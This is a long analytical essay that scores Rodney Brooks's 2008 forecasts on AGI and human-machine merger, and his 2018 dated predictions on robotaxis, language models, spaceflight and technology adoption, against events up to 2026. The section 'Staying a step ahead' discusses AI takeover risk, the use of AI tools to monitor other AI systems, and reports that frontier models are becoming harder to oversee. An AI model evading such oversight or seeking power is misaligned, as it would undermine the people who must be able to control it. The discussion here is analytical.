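Ege Erdil, a more cautious AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent in the debate, which Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, was Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

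Brooks "strongly" suspected that AGI would not come before 2030, which suggests he would have given it a fairly small chance. Erdil's 20% is for a harder achievement with a deadline one year earlier, so a machine that merely equalled people before 2030 should be likelier than that. If ability is all that counts, Brooks's forecast therefore looks less than secure even from the cautious side of the debate.

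But his definition also requires consciousness. Besides their picture test, Koch and Tononi proposed a theory in which consciousness depends on integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera sensor with a million independent light detectors would have none as a whole. Putting a number on this quantity, as the theory does, might provide the test Brooks's forecast needs, but Tononi added that measuring it was feasible only for very simple systems.

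The part of claim 2 about consciousness is therefore too vague to score, but the part about ability can be proved wrong, and that is what matters to anyone who planned around the forecast.

### The rival dates of 2008

Brooks's date looks different when compared with the others in the special report, to which Zorpette and Horgan also contributed. The table briefly quotes each forecaster and gives Kurzweil's dates as Brooks reported them.

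| Forecaster | Forecast in 2008 | Dates it allows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophe | Up to 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | Superhuman AGI in two or three decades | About 2028 to 2038 | Open |
| Rodney Brooks | Strongly suspects no AGI before 2030 | 2030 or later | Open |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Doubts it will happen in the next couple of centuries | After about 2200 | Open, with the evidence well against it |

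Vinge expected the arrival by 2030, while Brooks expected it no sooner than that year. Both could be right if it happens during 2030, or if a superhuman machine appears earlier but is not conscious. Otherwise, one of them will be proved wrong within a few years.

Brooks and Kurzweil, by contrast, were close on timing, and any date from 2030 to 2038 would fit both forecasts. They disagreed mainly about how gradually the change would come.

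The doubts of Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, look the weakest so far. He based them on the complexity of intelligence, and machines have since mastered many of the things that seemed complex. He hasn't been proved wrong, because his two centuries have barely started. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, was also sceptical, for a reason that has held up better. He pointed out that people can manipulate their fingers, and he didn't see how machines would match that even if they became intellectually more capable than us.

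### Brain implants are still for patients

The merger claim is about which will happen first, people merging with machines or standalone machines outperforming people in general. Neither has happened yet, and judging which is closer requires looking at what implants do for the people who have them.

In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. The device reads the signals there and sends them to a computer, so he can move a cursor by thinking about it. Before the implant, he tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth.

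Other implants restore speech. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to motor neuron disease. His implant turns attempts to speak into synthesized words, and he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

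These are remarkable results for the people concerned. They restore abilities lost to illness or injury, such as moving a cursor or speaking, that healthy people already have. Arbaugh's implant carries his intentions out to a computer, where he uses the same AI as everyone else. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which describes the ambition better than the device.

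Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis or severe speech loss and an upcoming one for people with severe vision impairment, but none for healthy volunteers. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that study groups were small and sometimes overlapped, that long-term monitoring was incomplete, and that no design could be called "generally safe".

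Older implants have reached many more people. The number of cochlear implants had reached one million by 2022, according to the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng. About 160,000 people had received deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, by 2019, according to a review by Andres Lozano and colleagues. Both technologies are mature, and neither gives its user any machine intelligence.

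Meanwhile, more than a billion people use AI through devices outside their bodies, and the economic forces Brooks relied on help explain why. Horgan warned in 2008 that electrodes must be inserted through holes in the skull, which risks infection and brain damage. A phone requires no surgery, and its owner can switch to a better model the day it comes out, whereas replacing an implant means another operation. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to choose the implant, and nobody has demonstrated one.

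Vinge came closer to what happened. His essay in the special report included a scenario in which people become smarter through better interfaces with computers. His example was a wearable display, with nothing implanted, that overlaid search results and mathematical models on what the wearer saw.

### Could a phone count as a merger?

On a generous reading, Brooks was right that people would merge with machines, because they already rely so heavily on phones and assistants. This reading has some merit, since many people would find it harder to work without their assistant than without their glasses, and Brooks did mention "advanced sensory devices", which someone could wear.

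Carrying a smartphone doesn't count as the merger Brooks forecast. He wrote of people changing from purely biological entities into "mixtures of biology and technology", and of putting the machines' technology "right into our own heads and bodies", whereas a phone stays outside the body. Counting phones, like counting cochlear implants, would also make the forecast true before he wrote it, since millions of people already carried smartphones by June 2008.

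A more serious problem is that the intelligence in a phone assistant mostly runs on a company's servers and doesn't depend on who is using it, or on whether anyone is. This makes it the standalone kind of machine that Brooks contrasted with the merger. If using it counted as merging with it, a superhuman assistant would be both a standalone superhuman machine and a merger on the day of its release, so there would be no order of events to forecast.

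The merger claim is therefore still open, but the evidence is strongly against it. For it to come true, standalone AI must stall or implants for healthy people must arrive very soon. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the leading companies are only now moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials, the larger studies that regulators want before approval. Those trials are for patients, and healthy people would presumably get implants later. That may still happen in time if full automation takes until Erdil's median of 2040 or beyond, but it almost certainly won't if Patel's dates are right.

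### Staying a step ahead

No takeover has happened, as claim 6 forecast. This deserves little credit so far, because for most of the years since 2008 no machine could have attempted one. The forecast is still open, and because it has no end date, it could fail at any time but can never be finally confirmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. His estimate doesn't cover whether such a machine would try.

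Brooks's reason, that people would stay a step ahead by adopting the same technology, is contradicted so far. People have not put the technology of the leading AI systems into their heads, and no implant has enabled anyone to outperform those systems. If people are safe today, it is for a different reason.

The reasoning was doubtful even in 2008. Brooks said that people would adopt "the new technologies used to build those machines", so the machines would have them first. Implants must then go through years of trials, while a company can put a new model to work at once. People who upgrade this way would normally be a step behind the machines.

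Brooks could reply that a person with the technology has everything the machine has and a human mind as well. That is an advantage only while the human mind adds something. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, the mathematician led at first and then fell behind, so the advantage can disappear within one project.

In a more modest version of the argument, people could stay in control without implants by using AI tools to monitor other AI systems, and they would not need to be cleverer than any of them. This is roughly what AI companies try to do, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Brooks's essay did not discuss the engineering problem of making oversight keep up with the models, because he expected the merger to make such oversight unnecessary.

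## Brooks's dated predictions since 2018 and how the essay compares

Only three of the essay's seven claims included a year or a span of years, but nearly every forecast in the next set Brooks published had a date. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks promised to review the list every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He complained that pundits could make wild predictions without answering for them, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him to his.

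### How the scorecard works

Brooks uses three labels. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, so the forecast fails if the event happens before 2028. "BY 2031" means the event will have happened by that year. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window.

Each January Brooks colours the dates that have come due to mark them as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers things that seem to have arrived much sooner than he forecast but that, in his view, are not what companies promised, mostly because people out of sight are helping the machines.

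Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of a technology was new. He counted electric cars and reusable rockets as easy because engineers could build on a century of car parts and 75 years of liquid-fuelled rockets. A hyperloop, which would send passengers through a tube at hundreds of miles an hour, needed seals, life support and rescue procedures that nobody had demonstrated. He then allowed extra time for adoption. His example was IPv6, which engineers defined in 1996 to replace the internet's existing addressing system. Brooks wrote that, using his own method, he would have predicted universal adoption by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

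Brooks ended the long tables in July 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven predictions before their dates had passed, which left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). His yearly reviews will continue without the tables. In January 2026, he concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

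### Results by label

The tables contain 53 dates, if an entry with two or three dates counts two or three times. Brooks has settled 34 of them, including the seven early calls. His written comments give these results:

| Label | Settled | Right | Wrong | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| BY | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| NIML | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A plain year (2025) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

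Brooks's NET ("no earlier than") record looks superb partly because a NET forecast is right whether the event comes late or never. Most new technologies arrive late or never, so somebody who knew nothing about cars or rockets could do well by writing NET beside every invention. A NET forecast can also count as right even if it was far too optimistic. Brooks said electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he counts the forecast as accurate while also calling it wildly optimistic. He also counts as accurate his forecast that no cargo would land on Mars before 2026, though he now thinks a landing is many years off.

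In his defence, Brooks's NET dates were bold when he published them. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of them has come true, even late. People called Brooks a pessimist in 2018, but he was far closer than the industry. This is good evidence that he judged the hype well, but weaker evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

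He did less well on the BY dates, which test that ability. Three of his six successes concern academics and journalists noticing the limits of deep learning (the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI). One of these three had a deadline of 2017, which had already passed when he published the post on the first day of 2018. Of the other five BY dates, he got three right. He predicted that a second American company would launch people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did so in 2024. He also missed with his forecast of weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. Adding the plain-year forecast, which he also marks as missed, gives three right out of six, a much lower rate than 22 out of 24, though the numbers are small.

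### A date that changed

One date in Brooks's predictions changed after publication, although he has written that he never altered the predictions or their dates. In the original post, he predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would come no earlier than (NET) 2022. Brooks (2021) kept that date when he reviewed the prediction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. By January 2023 the table had "NET 2021", and later tables repeat it.

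This was probably a copying slip. Brooks judged the forecast correct on 1 January 2022, the first day a NET 2022 forecast could be judged. The change also didn't help him, since by his definition no such service existed before either year, and if anything it made an accurate forecast look less bold.

His definition of "driverless" matters much more. In October 2020 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, opened a service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to count it because remote staff oversaw the cars. He had said in January 2019, before the launch, that "driverless" ruled out a person operating the car remotely. But that condition does not appear in his 2018 post, and Waymo's staff were overseeing the cars, not operating them.

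### Four entries scored again

| Entry | Date | Brooks's verdict | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Accurate | Borne out so far, on the meaning he gave in 2018 |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in a major US city | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Too vague to score |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Accurate, called early | Still open, almost certain to hold |
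| A conversational agent with long-term context | Deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Borne out so far, on the 2018 wording |

Brooks counts large language models, which took over public discussion of AI in 2023, as the "next big thing" he predicted. He had also said that the idea would already be in print, and the paper introducing the transformer had appeared in June 2017. One objection is that language models are deep learning, not something beyond it. Brooks's comments from January 2022 strengthen this objection. He saw two or three candidates but noted that all came out of deep learning, and concluded that there was "still no completely new" big thing.

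The forecast holds up because Brooks clarified it in the comments under the original post. When a commenter named Yann objected that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he had never meant it would. He expected a new "poster child" for AI, one that applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. Language models fit that description well, and he gave it five years in advance. But he did not say what the new thing would be, and he admits that he had no idea and was lucky with the year.

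The taxi forecast for 2032 is the most contested. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like the one he had described, but he did not mark his forecast wrong, because people help the cars. Remote staff tell a stuck car to change lanes or ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and cars blocked junctions.

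It is unclear how often the cars need help. Brooks cited reports that they needed it every mile or two. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of that year's review, a commenter had heard from friends that they went more than 100 miles without help. The same commenter thought Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another commenter wanted the predictions on an outside forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where Brooks would not be scoring them himself.

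Brooks then made a concession to his critics in July 2026 by letting services with remote helpers count towards the 50-city forecast, which makes that forecast easier to refute. If the same rule applied to the 2032 entry, Waymo's cars would count as driverless and would have arrived about eight years early. He could still object that Waymo chooses where to stop. In August 2026 one of its cars left him somewhere other than his house, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support. He could also argue that the 2018 post required "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that Waymo's revenue of about $350 million a year doesn't show that it makes a profit. People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether he was right, so the entry is too vague to score. But most of what a passenger in 2018 would have imagined did arrive early.

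The 50-city forecast is much simpler. It runs until the end of 2027 and is unlikely to fail. Waymo served five US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would then need to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove Brooks wrong. It also pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Brooks may have scored his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. In 2018 he described an agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he thought ChatGPT, which could by then talk aloud, had met the second condition but not the first, because it could remember only the current conversation. OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT that year, and from April 2025 it could draw on a user's earlier conversations, at first only for paying customers. This memory is a crude version of the "side mechanism" that Brooks said in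 January 2026 was still needed.

By then he was asking for things that were not in the forecast, including continuous updating of the model and an agent that talks as if it understands people's emotions and expectations. Those are reasonable requirements, and current assistants are much better at remembering notes about a user than at learning anything new from one. The stricter definition kept his score from falling on Waymo but lowered it by a point on the conversational agent.

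### "May find a niche"

The tables leave out some of Brooks's worst calls, which he made in the surrounding text. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT later grew from, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". Two years later, about a month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) that large language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems. He expected the novelty to wear off when people tried to build real products. He compared ChatGPT to a generator of dreams, which are sometimes insightful and sometimes nonsense, and told readers to calm down. He thought the best candidate for the next big thing was a blend of neural networks with older, symbol-based AI.

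The wide use of AI today contradicts Brooks's niche remark. His remark about general intelligence is still open. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his January 2024 warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Almost three years later, no such collapse has happened. The forecast isn't technically wrong because he hedged it, but the hedge also leaves it with very little value.

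Brooks misjudged the models partly because he applied a good rule too widely. He distinguished performance from competence, so he knew that fluent answers don't prove understanding, and he was right to expect mistakes. When he first tried ChatGPT for programming, it gave him detailed instructions that relied on functions that did not exist. But an unreliable tool can still be very useful if its user can check the output easily, and a programmer finds out quickly when a function is missing. By January 2026 he was praising coding assistants for "real progress" in a field he called high-impact but narrow.

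In January 2025, Brooks was still confident that AI was not on the verge of replacing scientists or eliminating coding as a job. Both jobs still exist, so he has been right so far. His claim about scientists looks less secure since November 2026, when Claude, with Alpöge guiding the approach, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The two records side by side

The 2018 list is better forecasting than the essay because its predictions can be shown to be wrong. Brooks has had to write "I was too optimistic" beside them several times, whereas the essay's "10 years, or it may take 100" is too wide a range to force such an admission. Reviewing the list every year also exposed problems that are hard to see in a single essay, such as his shifting use of "driverless".

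The essay and the list also differ in subject, since the essay is about what machines will be able to do and what will become of people, while the list is mostly about products, sales and services. Those take longer to arrive than abilities do, so a forecaster can be right about deployment while underestimating the technology. Language models are the clearest case. The 2018 post said that AI would consist of "point solutions" for a long time, and that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that people can do. Today's models fall short of AGI, but they are hardly point solutions, since a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

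A few entries overlap with the essay. The closest to the essay's AGI with humanlike consciousness is a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it. In 2008 Brooks suspected that such an AGI would not exist before 2030. Ten years later he labelled the robot NIML ("not in my lifetime"), which put at least part of what the essay described beyond 2050. The list also has an AI system "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. Neither date has arrived, and the mouse prediction will be hard to judge because Brooks said he would need a whole new blog post to explain it.

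None of Brooks's dated predictions mentions implants or people adding machine parts to themselves, although the merger of people and machines was the essay's most distinctive forecast. The omission isn't a retraction, since Brooks picked subjects in which he saw a lot of hype and may not have thought that brain implants needed correcting. As a result, his yearly review has never covered this forecast, which was also the essay's weakest.

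Brooks's views on robot hands have moved back and forth. The essay expected humanoids with dexterous hands by mid-century. His 2018 list predicted that dexterous hands would be generally available sooner, between 2030 and 2040, although he added "I hope!" to the later date. In March 2025, one of his five predictions for the years up to 2036 was that deployable dexterity would remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond that year. All three forecasts could still be right, but only if hands improved very quickly between 2036 and 2040.

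The other predictions, which Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, set out together, are these:

- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, much as analog computers did, and will matter most for materials and physics.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the rate of human intervention will decide whether they pay.
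- Several replacements for today's artificial neurons will appear by 2036, without a clear winner.
- Useful language models will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and other software will keep them boxed in.

These predictions return partway to the style of the 2008 essay. Brooks says they are about whether things will happen within the decade, not when. He judges them himself, and words such as "pathetic" and "boxed in" leave him a lot of room for interpretation. The forecast about neurons is the easiest to refute, since one clear winner before 2036 would be enough.

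### Can AI spread faster than Linux did?

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks explains the reasoning behind most of his dates. He argues that people make bad forecasts because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds.

A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer, as with neural networks. After the breakthrough, people rush into the field, and major improvements come about every six months. Hype grows much faster than research. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertising he saw on them was for agents.

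Deployment at scale is also slow. Software typically takes twenty years or more, even though copying it costs nothing. Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was famous among computer science students within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. Reshaping the world economy takes longest, more than fifty years of continuous deployment, as it did with electrification and container shipping.

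A reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, and suggested ten years for generative AI instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples, and compared it to expecting the Second Coming in one's own lifetime. His warning about wishful thinking is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because whether AI spreads faster than Linux did is a question of fact. If Brooks rules out exceptions in advance, he will miss a real one.

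The evidence supports the reader on individual use. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and within four years AI had more than a billion users. Brooks's account partly allows for this, because he says that software spreads easily "if the machines already exist", and people already had phones and computers. They also needed no training to type a question.

In 2018 Brooks gave a more useful rule than a standard twenty years for software. A commenter had pointed out how quickly mobile phones had changed society. Brooks replied that the new phones could exist alongside the old infrastructure, so nobody had to give anything up, whereas driverless cars would have to take city space from people already using it. By that reasoning, chatbots should spread quickly and robotaxis slowly, as they have.

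Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in total by the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. He puts this growth at 38% a year, a very high rate for any complex technology to sustain.

His argument is stronger for businesses and the economy as a whole. A billion people can ask a chatbot questions without any company reorganising its work around the answers, and he is right that many firms wait to see how others fare. The exceptions so far are close to the technology, above all Anthropic, where METR found that AI was speeding up the company's research. If other industries took fifty years from ChatGPT's release to follow, they would do so in about 2072.
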